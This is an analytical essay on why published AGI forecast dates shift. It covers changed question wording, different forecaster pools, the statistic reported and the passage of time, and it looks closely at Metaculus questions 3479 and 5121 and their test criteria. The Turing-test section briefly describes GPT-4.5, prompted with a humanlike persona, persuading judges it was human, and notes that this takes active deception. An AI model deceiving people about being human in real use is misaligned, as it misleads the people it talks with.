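# Measuring changes in AGI forecasts when definitions and questions change

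## What can change in an AGI forecast besides belief

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI systems that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do, unlike systems that do one job, such as playing chess. Published forecasts of when it will arrive vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models that project computing power. It also cites estimates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation.

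Both later dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which put different questions to random subsets of one group of AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Differences in expertise, evidence or the date of asking therefore cannot explain the 69 years between the answers. The subsets differed in the question they were asked and in what came just before it on the form.

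In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of AI and found evidence for an old saying in the field, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Since 2020, by contrast, the published dates have moved earlier, in some series by decades. Different methods agree on the direction of this movement, which Sarma and colleagues count as evidence in its favor. But a published date can move without anyone changing their mind, so the size of the movement is a poor guide to how far opinion has shifted unless one knows what else changed.

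### One forecast, several dates

A forecaster who names a single year for AGI is usually summarizing something larger, a spread of probability over all the years in which it might arrive. Take an invented forecaster, writing at the start of 2027, with these beliefs:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in the period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
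| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 15% | 30% |
| 2030 | 12% | 42% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| 2032–2040 | 25% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | |

Her median date, by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, is the end of 2031, where the right-hand column reaches 50%. Her modal year, the single year she thinks most likely, is 2029. Her 10% date, or tenth percentile, is about halfway through 2028, when the running total passes 10%. All three dates accurately describe the same belief, yet they are up to three and a half years apart. She has no usable average date because she gives some probability to AGI never arriving, which is one good reason to prefer the median.

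The mode comes before the median here because the spread is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive before today, but it might arrive very late. Real forecasts often have the same shape. In August 2025, the public forecasting website Metaculus showed a 25% date of January 2026, a median of April 2027 and a 75% date of June 2030 for its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The 25% date was fifteen months before the median, and the 75% date was more than three years after it.

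A long tail also affects how far a date moves when beliefs change. In the table, five percentage points of probability cover four months in 2029 but almost seven years between 2041 and 2060. The same small change in belief will therefore move a near median by months and a distant one by years. Moving a forecast centered on 2116 ten years earlier may reflect a smaller change in belief than moving one centered on 2030 two years earlier.

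### What the date is a date for

AGI has no agreed test. The label covers both breadth and level of ability but specifies neither. Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI's founding charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", which leaves open which tasks count and how many of them make "most". The difficulty has become clearer because existing systems do some hard things very well and some easy things badly. Henry Papadatos, director of the French nonprofit SaferAI, says in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that the term made sense from far away, when AI systems were narrow.

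Some researchers have tried to supply a yardstick. Sarma and colleagues describe one, by Hendrycks and others, that scores AI systems against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the critical weaknesses. That is one proposal among many, however, and each forecast still sets its own target. Five kinds of target recur:

| Target | Condition |
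|---|---|
| A list of tests | One AI system passes every test on a list that someone wrote in advance. |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. |
| Transformative AI | AI causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. |
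| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, while the other end points are defined by abilities, which can arrive well before their effects. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across whole sectors, though they add that software spreads faster. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists further end points people mean when they discuss timelines, including the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

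TED-AI could reasonably come before HLMI, because HLMI's "every task" includes physical work and TED-AI's "cognitive tasks" do not. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to justify. Grace and colleagues' respondents placed the two 69 years apart, although these targets look like nearly the same event, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the gap exists.

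The definitions also become less accurate as people repeat them. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, wording that comes from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom and is much easier to meet than "every task better and more cheaply". They also describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although Grace and colleagues had told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues concede that some respondents may have misread the question in the same way. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, changes "better and more cheaply" to "better or more cheaply", which a cheap but mediocre machine could satisfy. Comparing two forecasts therefore requires checking the wording the forecasters were given.

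### Who makes the forecasts

Most of the dates in circulation come from open platforms, surveys or named forecasters.

Metaculus is the main open platform for this subject. Its users enter a probability distribution for a question and can revise it at any time, and the site combines their entries into a "community prediction". Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when and how it is settled. A question can stay open for years, which produces a long and detailed record, but the group of users forecasting on it changes over that time.

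Surveys can reach people who don't use forecasting sites. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, in the third of a series of very similar surveys. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* distinguishes cross-sectional designs, which survey different people from the same population each time, from panels, which return to the same people. Even panels lose some members and gain others. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel on AI called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

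Some forecasters publish under their own names and explain their revisions. The best documented are the members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI. It is clear who is answering, but the milestone and the statistic may still change from one post to the next.

### Five ways for the number to move

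A published AGI date can move because beliefs changed, the question's wording or criteria changed, different people answered, someone reported a different statistic, or time passed. Several of these usually happen together.

A change in belief is easiest to see when the same person answers the same question twice. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

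Differences in wording can produce a larger gap than that without any change in belief. In late October 2025, the Metaculus page for the question that Anthony (2020) posted showed October 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and June 2033 for the first "general" one. Wording also includes the conditions attached to a question. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI assuming that science continues without major disruption. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, and their main forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a slowdown came to seem more likely, a forecast without that assumption would move later, while theirs would stay the same.

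A forecast can also change because different people answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median date for an AI that succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 2037 among the public. No fixed correction will remove this effect, because the order of the groups can change. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament on existential risks, superforecasters expected advanced AI later than experts did, in 2060 rather than 2046.

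A forecast can appear to change when only the reported statistic has changed. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the group's old modal year, 2027, with newer figures based on medians, and so misstated how far its forecasts had moved. Similarly, if a reporter quoted the invented forecaster's mode one month and her median the next, her forecast would appear to have slipped by more than two years, even though she had revised nothing.

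The passage of time alone can change a forecast. If the median date stays the same, the predicted wait for AGI shrinks by a year every year. Each year without AGI is also some reason to move the date later. Epoch AI, explaining a model by Tom Davidson, treats the years from 1956 to 2021 as 65 failed trials that affect the estimated chance of success in the next one.

### Comparing like with like

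Survey researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Smith's first law in *The Laws of Studying Societal Change* (2005) is "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." If the wording, answer options or surrounding questions change between two surveys, researchers cannot separate the trend from the effect of the new procedure. In January 2003, for example, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Question order can also affect answers. In December 2008, 78% of respondents said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 88% when a question about President Bush's performance came first.

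A like-for-like comparison of AGI forecasts uses answers to the same question, with the same wording, criteria and conditions, given as the same statistic by the same group or an equivalent one. It also needs the date of each forecast, so that the reader can allow for the time that passed. Groups are equivalent if they were selected in the same way from the same population, such as two random samples of authors from the same conferences. A website's active users in 2020 and in 2026 would not be equivalent groups unless there is separate evidence that they resemble each other. The safest comparison uses a matched panel, the people who answered the same question in both rounds.

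Smith's second law covers cases in which a question keeps the same wording but stops measuring the same thing. In the late 1940s, American pollsters asked whether people expected the country to fight in another war within ten years, and everyone took this to mean something like the Second World War. After fighting broke out in Korea, the question became ambiguous, so the pollsters changed the wording to "world war". Defining AGI by a list of tests can cause a similar problem. Once AI systems have passed every test but one, a forecast for the whole list becomes a forecast for the remaining test.

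Smith recommends running the old and new measures together for a while. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, classified occupations under both its old and new schemes from 1988 to 1990 so researchers could join the two series. A forecasting platform could likewise ask the same people the old and new versions of a question and measure the gap between their answers.

Without such an overlap, knowing which question is harder can still show the minimum amount by which forecasts changed. Suppose a later question sets a harder condition, but similar forecasters give it an earlier median than the old question had. Their median for the old question must then have moved earlier by at least the difference. If the later question is easier, an earlier date may reflect only the easier condition. This reasoning assumes that forecasters are consistent across questions, and the answers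 about HLMI and FAOL give some reason to doubt that.

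## Metaculus's question on weakly general AI

Metaculus opened its question on weakly general AI on January 18, 2020, and AI systems have since met, or come close to meeting, much of what it requires. The question, number 3479 on the site, defines its target by a list of tests. A "single unified software system" must pass all four, each of which should be easy for a typical college-educated person:

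| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students on a full mathematics section from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
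| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play |

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense resolves. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. The SAT is an American college entrance exam, and a score of 600 out of 800 reached the 75th percentile in 2016. Montezuma's Revenge gives points so rarely that a program learning by trial and error gets little sign of whether it is doing well.

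In the copy of the text that Our World in Data (2023) published, the question resolves when someone demonstrates a qualifying system, or when developers state confidently and credibly that an existing system qualifies. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the vote comes much later, so the answer could be a date that has already passed.

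### Which tests AI systems have passed

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), which summarizes his post. He judged that GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent of the Loebner test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

The Winograd entry looks wrong as stated, because the question requires 90% on a robust version of the test and GPT-3 fell short. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored between 88% and 90% on the original schemas and no higher than 78% on WinoGrande, a larger collection built to resist guessing by word association. Even GPT-4 scored only 87.5% on WinoGrande. This hardly affects the forecast, because later models are much stronger. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about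 an early OpenAI agent, treats the Winograd, SAT and Turing tests as long since saturated.

The case that GPT-4 passed the SAT test is stronger. OpenAI reported a mathematics score of 700 out of 800, around the 89th percentile. However, the question limits the number of SAT exams in the training data to ten. Language models learn from a large share of the public web, where practice exams are common, and developers seldom publish a full list of their training data. A strict judge could therefore reject every large model, while a lenient one could ignore the limit, which dates from 2020, as outdated.

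Nobody in these discussions credits a system with passing the Atari test. Progress on the game was slower than forecasters expected. In Metaculus's *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021), 35 forecasters predicted the best score by February 2023 for a system without built-in knowledge of the game. Their median was about 1.08 million points, and the actual best score was 43,791. The miss suggests that the game was either harder than they thought or less interesting to researchers, although a high score is different from exploring every room within 100 hours.

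The Operator post argues that AI can already do what the Atari test was meant to measure. Its author had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a simple platform game, meant to require similar thinking to the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and asked Operator to play it. Operator worked out which objects were dangerous and how to use a poorly explained grappling tool. It also got stuck on a ladder because it could not see that it was climbing, and it finished only after several hints. The author concludes that Operator meets the criterion's original intention, but concedes that the real game's visual and motor demands seemed far beyond it. One attempt at an easier game, completed with hints, is weak evidence for that conclusion.

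The case is stronger for newer systems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against many proposed tests of general intelligence. One is ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and must infer the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human. A system with those skills may well be able to explore all 24 rooms, but someone still has to test it.

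Mollick's tally also names three different systems, whereas the question requires one. A current model can presumably do the schemas and the exam as well as its predecessors, but someone still has to put that same model through all four tests, including those that now attract little interest. For Astra's performance on the Turing test, AGI Society cites only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models.

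### The Turing test and the prize that ended

GPT-4.5's place in the tally appears to rest on a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time without those instructions.

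Users of Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money betting market about a stricter Turing test, objected that five minutes is too short and that the judges were weak. One pointed out that random guessing is right half the time, so judges who are wrong 73% of the time do worse than chance. This is a fair criticism of the judges, but pushing people below chance also takes active deception, the skill a Turing test rewards.

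The Loebner contest was more demanding. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a final with four judges, four bots, four humans and four rounds. In each round, each judge questioned one bot and one human for 25 minutes. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. GPT-4.5's 73% would exceed that threshold, but Jones and Bergen used non-expert judges and gave them only five minutes.

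The LessWrong post argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weakness can keep probing it, whereas an exam exposes a weakness only if one of its fixed questions happens to test it. Bots first qualified for the contest by answering 20 preset questions with no follow-up, and the post says a suitably fine-tuned GPT-4 would probably look human on those. But in free conversation, an unpracticed judge could typically spot the chatbots of early 2023 within two minutes. That observation is out of date since GPT-4.5's result, though the argument about longer questioning by experts still holds.

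A bot also has to avoid giving answers that a person wouldn't know. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, said that giving the exact population of Norway would not seem very human. The LessWrong author expected fine-tuning or prompting to solve this fairly easily, and the gap between GPT-4.5's two scores supports that. Some Manifold users see a different obstacle, that companies keep their best models from passing as human. One sold a position because they expected this to cause a delay of years, unrelated to the models' ability.

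The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, in a format without judges. When a question's criterion names a contest, the contest provides a fixed procedure and an organizer to run the test, and forecasters lose both if it ends. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the prize itself. Five forecasters answered it, with a median of July 2031, and it resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025.

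Question 3479 survived because it requires only a test of the Loebner type, but someone has to decide which features such a test must have. Metaculus administrators looked at old transcripts, in which judges had given the bots Winograd schemas, and interpreted the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Five-minute chats with untrained participants would probably not qualify under that interpretation. It doesn't specify how long the questioning should last, and people assume different lengths. The Operator post says two hours, which is a rule from Metaculus's stricter AGI question.

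Forecasters disagreed about this test even when asked about it alone. Metaculus's *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed to new forecasts by December 2024, before the GPT-4.5 study. Its 791 forecasters had a combined estimate of 60%, with a displayed range of 40% to 75%.

### How the date moved

In July 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave the median for question 3479 as January 2026, about 25 years earlier than at the start of 2020. That puts the first forecasts at around 2051. The series then ran as follows:

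| Date of reading | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | | About 2051 | | The Decoder |
| July 2023 | | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| July 2025 | December 2025 | May 2027 | May 2030 | Anthony |
| August 2025 | January 2026 | April 2027 | June 2030 | Anthony |
| October 2025 | | October 2027 | | Anthony |
| June 2026 | November 2026 | June 2028 | March 2032 | Metaculus |
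| Second half of 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 | Metaculus |

The median forecast date moved about 25 years earlier over three and a half years, then began to move later. By June 2026 it was almost two and a half years later than it had been in July 2023. Nearly three years had passed between those readings, so the expected wait had shrunk only from about two and a half years to two. The median then moved more than nine months earlier within a few months at most. At the latest reading the question was still open, with about 1,800 forecasters.

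Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records that the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025 when that market opened, which is earlier than the January 2026 median.

AI systems improved greatly while the forecast date moved more than two years later. GPT-5 (2025) scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 (2023) on the measure of ten cognitive areas. Progress that forecasters already expected would not have moved the date, so the shift needs another explanation.

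### Why the date slipped

Some of the slip came from correcting forecasts that were too early. In May 2023 the community gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the criteria by July 2024. The LessWrong author found it hard to imagine how that could happen. When the summer of 2024 passed without a qualifying system, forecasters who had expected one by then had to choose a later date.

Forecasters' attention to the exact wording of the criteria probably explains more of it. One user of Manifold's weak AGI market bet against AI meeting the criteria by the end of 2025, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. Someone who reasons this way will wait for an Atari result no matter how capable AI becomes. It is unclear how many Metaculus forecasters do the same. In October 2025, Anthony's question page listed five factors that users thought might move the date, and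 none mentioned any of the four tests. The top two by votes were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, so at least some of the voters were joking.

A third possibility is that AI is already good enough and forecasters are waiting for someone to test it. Users of the Manifold market on the stricter Turing test could name only one scheduled test, which they expected in 2029 and which would settle a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. But for question 3479, a delay in testing should matter less than it seems to. If the author and his experts decided in 2029 that a system announced in 2026 had qualified, the answer would be 2026. Forecasters who thought an existing system would eventually qualify should therefore have put their probability on dates that had already passed.

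The combined forecast instead put most of the probability on systems that nobody had yet announced. In July 2025 it gave only a 25% chance to all dates up to late December 2025, and in June 2026 it gave only 25% to all dates up to mid-November 2026. Slow testing could still explain part of this if forecasters expected examiners to skip older systems and test the newest ones.

Forecasters might also have expected a strict ruling from the author and his two experts. Other Metaculus questions offer a check on this. A system must pass every test on the list, so a consistent forecaster's median for the list cannot be earlier than her median for any single test. In October 2025 the median for Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, almost 19 months later than the median for all of question 3479. If the two groups of forecasters held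 similar views, they did not expect the ruling to require a Turing test as hard as that one. The comparison is loose, since 175 people forecast on the long Turing test and about 1,700 on question 3479.

In August 2025, Metaculus's *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median of February 2026 for learning the Atari game in under 30 minutes. That was more than a year before the median for the full list, which allows 100 hours. Learning to play may not require exploring all 24 rooms, and only 61 people answered. Still, the result suggests that the Turing test or the single-system rule delayed the forecast more than the game did, contrary to Mollick's tally.

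These comparisons are consistent with forecasters expecting a moderately strict Turing test, harder than five minutes with untrained judges but easier than a long session with experts, and not with their thinking that existing systems had already done enough. The sharp drop during 2026 probably has a different cause. The forecast for Metaculus's stricter AGI question also moved earlier between the same two readings, which points to general AI news rather than a new interpretation of the Loebner clause.

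### What a nearly satisfied question measures

Metaculus's question requires AI to pass four tests, so it can't resolve before AI has passed the last of them. In January 2020, a forecaster had to consider all four, which covered conversation, common sense, mathematics and learning from experience. Her answer depended on how quickly AI would advance across a broad range of abilities, so it was a reasonable proxy for her view about general AI. Now that AI has passed three of the tests, her answer depends only on progress at an Atari game or on how a bot would fare against suspicious judges.

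Forecasters disagree about which test remains, so two people who enter the same date may be forecasting different events. Mollick and the Operator author take the remaining test to be the game, while the LessWrong argument and the Metaculus administrators' reading point to the Turing test.

Forecasters' views on AGI can differ just as much. AGI Society reports that after the release of Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test. Someone who agrees with Huang and Brockman could still enter 2028 for question 3479, expecting the first proper examination to take place that year on a system that does not exist yet. Someone who thinks AGI is 30 years away could enter 2027 after hearing that a laboratory plans to run the Atari test. Their combined forecast would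 not show when either of them expects AGI.

A near date also can't move much earlier. With the median two years away, even a large gain in confidence can bring it forward by little more than two years, while a dispute over the criteria can easily push it back by that much.

The early part of the series is therefore better evidence about opinion than the later part, though still imperfect. GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023 each brought some of the tests within reach. A forecaster who learned that GPT-4 had done well on the SAT could reasonably move her date earlier without changing her mind about anything the question didn't test.

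## Metaculus's stricter AGI question and its wording

Metaculus opened a harder question about AGI on August 23, 2020, seven months after the one on weakly general AI. Its author, Matthew Barnett, drafted it at a time when forum users were complaining that the first question's tests fell well short of what most people mean by AGI. The new question, number 5121, asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "general AI system". One unified system must again pass four tests. The earlier tests were meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person, whereas these only have to be possible for "at least some humans". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question, gives them in full:

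| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can send text, images and audio files |
| Model car | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, without help, from instructions written for people |
| Question answering | Average at least 90% across all the subjects in an exam-style dataset by Dan Hendrycks and others, with at least 75% in every subject |
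| Coding | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS, with only the first answer to each counting |

In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask difficult questions designed to reveal which participant is the machine. "Unified" means, for example, that the system can explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. The question can be resolved in the same ways as question 3479, except that the author and his two experts can settle it by vote without waiting for a dispute.

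Some of these conditions are loosely worded. The system must pass the Turing test "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough, and Metaculus administrators decide whether the test was well designed. The text sets no pass mark, whereas Barnett's later question on a long, informed, adversarial Turing test requires at least half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. For the car, the system can use any "appropriate actuators", meaning robot arms and hands, so crude hardware could delay the question's resolution even if the software were capable of the task.

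By early 2025, GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on the question-answering dataset, close to the required average. GPT-4 had scored only 22% on the coding problems, but AI coding has improved greatly since. Several commentators expected the model-car assembly test to be the last one an AI would pass.

### How the two questions changed

Metaculus has edited both questions since they opened. Surviving copies and quotations give a range of dates for each change:

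| Question | Change | Earliest likely date | Latest likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3479 | Title changed from "artificial general intelligence" to "weakly general AI" | Spring 2022 | January 2023 |
| 3479 | Defined term changed from "an artificial general intelligence" to "AI system" | Mid-2020 | March 2023 |
| 5121 | Criteria revised to name APPS | May 2021 | Early 2025 |
| 5121 | Minimum of 75% in every subject removed | Early 2025 | February 2026 |
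| 5121 | End of the date scale moved from 2199 to 2079 | February 2025 | February 2026 |

One web address for Anthony's question 3479 still contains its first title, which asked when the first "artificial general intelligence system" would be "publicly known of", while the heading on the page says "weakly general". In February 2021, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* called the target "first AGI", as did a forum post from spring 2022. By January 2023, another website had reposted the question under the new title.

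The question's definition also changed, but its tests did not. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the text from about March 2023, and its thresholds match those in forum quotations of the original. One quotation omits the Winograd test, but another includes it, so the first is probably abridged rather than an earlier version.

Question 5121 has a similar leftover in its web address, which reads "date of artificial general intelligence", although its title now refers to a "general AI system". It is unclear when the title last used the phrase, or whether the phrase appeared only in a short label.

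Someone must have revised the criteria of question 5121 after people started forecasting, because the current text cannot all date from August 2020. The paper introducing the question-answering dataset appeared in September 2020, and the paper introducing APPS appeared in May 2021. The text also specifies a "circa-2021" model car.

A later edit made the question easier. A copy of the page from February 26, 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, requires only the 90% average and no longer sets a minimum for each subject. A system that scored 70% in one of the dataset's 57 subjects and 95% in the other 56 would average almost 95%, so it would fail the old requirement and pass the new one. But if forecasters already expected the car task to take longest, this edit should hardly have affected their dates.

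Metaculus appears to have kept existing forecasts through all these changes. Question 3479 kept its number and opening date, and the chart The Decoder printed in July 2023 ran from the first forecasts to the latest, while the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747. Metaculus did not restart question 5121 either, since its forecaster count rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to about 1,800 in October and was still about 1,800 in February 2026.

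A chart made this way may not show a sudden change on the day the question is edited. A forecaster who entered a date in 2021 and never returned has answered only the 2021 text. Any effect of the new wording appears over the following months, as other people join or revise their forecasts, so it is easy to mistake for a gradual change of opinion.

Shortening the date scale could also have moved the median, depending on how Metaculus treated the probability beyond 2079. The median would stay the same if Metaculus kept that probability as an answer of "later", but would move earlier if it discarded that probability and rescaled the rest. For example, if forecasters had put 8% beyond 2079, rescaling would move the median to the date by which they had previously given AGI a 46% chance of arriving. With the spread of forecasts in October 2025, that would be roughly nine months to a year before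 the old median.

### How the date moved

These are the readings for question 5121:

| Date of reading | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Minimum score in every subject? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About mid-2022 | | Mid-2057 | | Probably | The Decoder |
| October 2022 | | 2040 | | Probably | Forum post |
| July 2023 | | October 2031 | | Probably | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2031 | | Probably | 80,000 Hours |
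| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | Probably | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | Unclear | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | | No | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 | | No | Longterm Wiki |
| Second half of 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | No | Metaculus |

The February 2025 reading is from Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the March 2026 reading is from a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

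The first row is doubtful. In July 2023, The Decoder reported that the median had been mid-2057 a year earlier, a shift of about 25 years. But a forum user checking old predictions on what seems to be the same question listed the forecast as June 2036 in July 2022 and July 2043 in September 2022. Those dates are more consistent with the October forecast of 2040.

The Decoder probably looked back further than a year. It gave October 2042 as the median for question 3479 a year earlier, which matches the level before the forecast moved six years closer in spring 2022. If its figure for question 5121 also came from before that spring, the forecast could have fallen from 2057 to 2036 in a few months and then risen partway back. The 25-year fall would then be real but spread over more than a year, with much of it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

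The forum user's figures also imply that the median rose by seven years between July and September 2022. Question 3479 was just as unstable under its original title. Its median was 2032 in August 2020, 2036 in February 2021, 2047 in October 2021 and 2036 again in spring 2022, with no known change to the tests. Someone comparing only August 2020 with October 2021 would have concluded that AGI was getting further away. The size of any shift on these charts therefore depends heavily on the two dates compared.

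Since July 2023, the median for question 5121 has moved earlier by less than a year, from October 2031 to November 2030. It reached April 2030 in early 2025, slipped to June 2033 by October and then moved earlier again. The median has shifted by decades overall, but almost all of that change came before July 2023.

Metaculus removed the minimum score either while the median date was slipping later or early in its recovery. The removal cannot explain the slip, because an easier test should make the date earlier. If Metaculus made the edit before October 2025, forecasts for the original, harder version would have slipped at least as far. The clearest like-for-like comparison starts in February 2026, when both the easier wording and the shorter scale were in place. From then until the second half of the year, the median moved two years and five months earlier. However, Metaculus may have edited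 the question again during that period, and the forecasters may have changed.

Between February 2025 and the second half of 2026, the median date moved seven months later, while the 25% date moved about 17 months later and the 75% date moved 18 months earlier. Forecasters as a group became more certain about when a system would pass, although the shorter scale may account for part of the shift in the 75% date.

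Question 5121's median has also moved closer to question 3479's. It was almost six years later in July 2023, more than five and a half years later in October 2025, and about three years later in the second half of 2026. Between the last two dates, the median for 5121 moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the median for 3479, the weaker question, moved about a month earlier.

### Whether passing the tests would mean AGI

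David Mathers raised the main objection to question 5121 when an organization cited it as evidence that AGI might arrive by 2030. Mathers pointed out that a system could pass by doing well on two benchmarks, building a model car, and imitating a person in conversation, without showing that it could replace knowledge workers in every job. None of the tests requires work over days or weeks, and AI systems at the time were poor at remembering what they had done and staying on course for that long. The question also doesn't test whether a system can learn a new task as quickly as a person.

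Mathers accepted that a system able to pass might be AGI in this stronger sense, or only a year or two of ordinary research away from it. But this is a substantial assumption, and people who cite the forecast as a date for AGI rarely defend it. Another critic argued that most of the tests are narrow tasks, and that training a system on a few of those is much easier than building one that can do almost anything. Requiring a unified system only partly addresses this objection, since a developer could train one model on all four tests.

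The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets traders bet on the same concern. Its creator suggests that a rigid model that can't develop new capabilities for itself might still meet Metaculus's criteria. The market resolves based on whether its creator is comfortable calling the first system to pass the Metaculus tests AGI. It gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, though it had very few traders and depends on one person's judgment.

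The organization that Mathers criticized agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy, but considered it the closest one available on a public forecasting site. For its own work it used a definition from researchers at Google DeepMind, under which an AI must match at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It acknowledged that the Metaculus question differs from this definition by including robotics and leaving out long-term planning. The robotics test makes the question stricter in one respect, because a system that cannot control a robot could meet DeepMind's definition but fail question 5121. The 80,000 Hours review of forecasts also criticizes the question for setting too demanding a robotics requirement and not requiring enough long-running work.

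However, the car test does not answer Mathers's objection, because skill with a robot hand is no evidence that a system can run a project for a month. The car test does weaken the complaint that all the tests are short, since a detailed 1:8 scale kit takes a person many hours to build. But the builder has instructions for each step, which a knowledge worker often lacks. The question could therefore resolve several years before or after AI can replace knowledge workers, depending on whether robotics or long-running work proves harder.

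The organization's other defense was that it cited the series mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. A poor proxy can still show this if the time forecasters expect between passing the tests and replacing workers stays about the same, but that gap may have changed. In 2020 a forecaster could reasonably assume that an AI able to pass hard exams and write good programs could also do most office work. Language models then became good at exams and programming but remained unreliable at longer jobs. A forecaster who noticed this would have brought forward her date for passing the tests by more than her date for replacing office workers.

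### Whether forecasters answer the title

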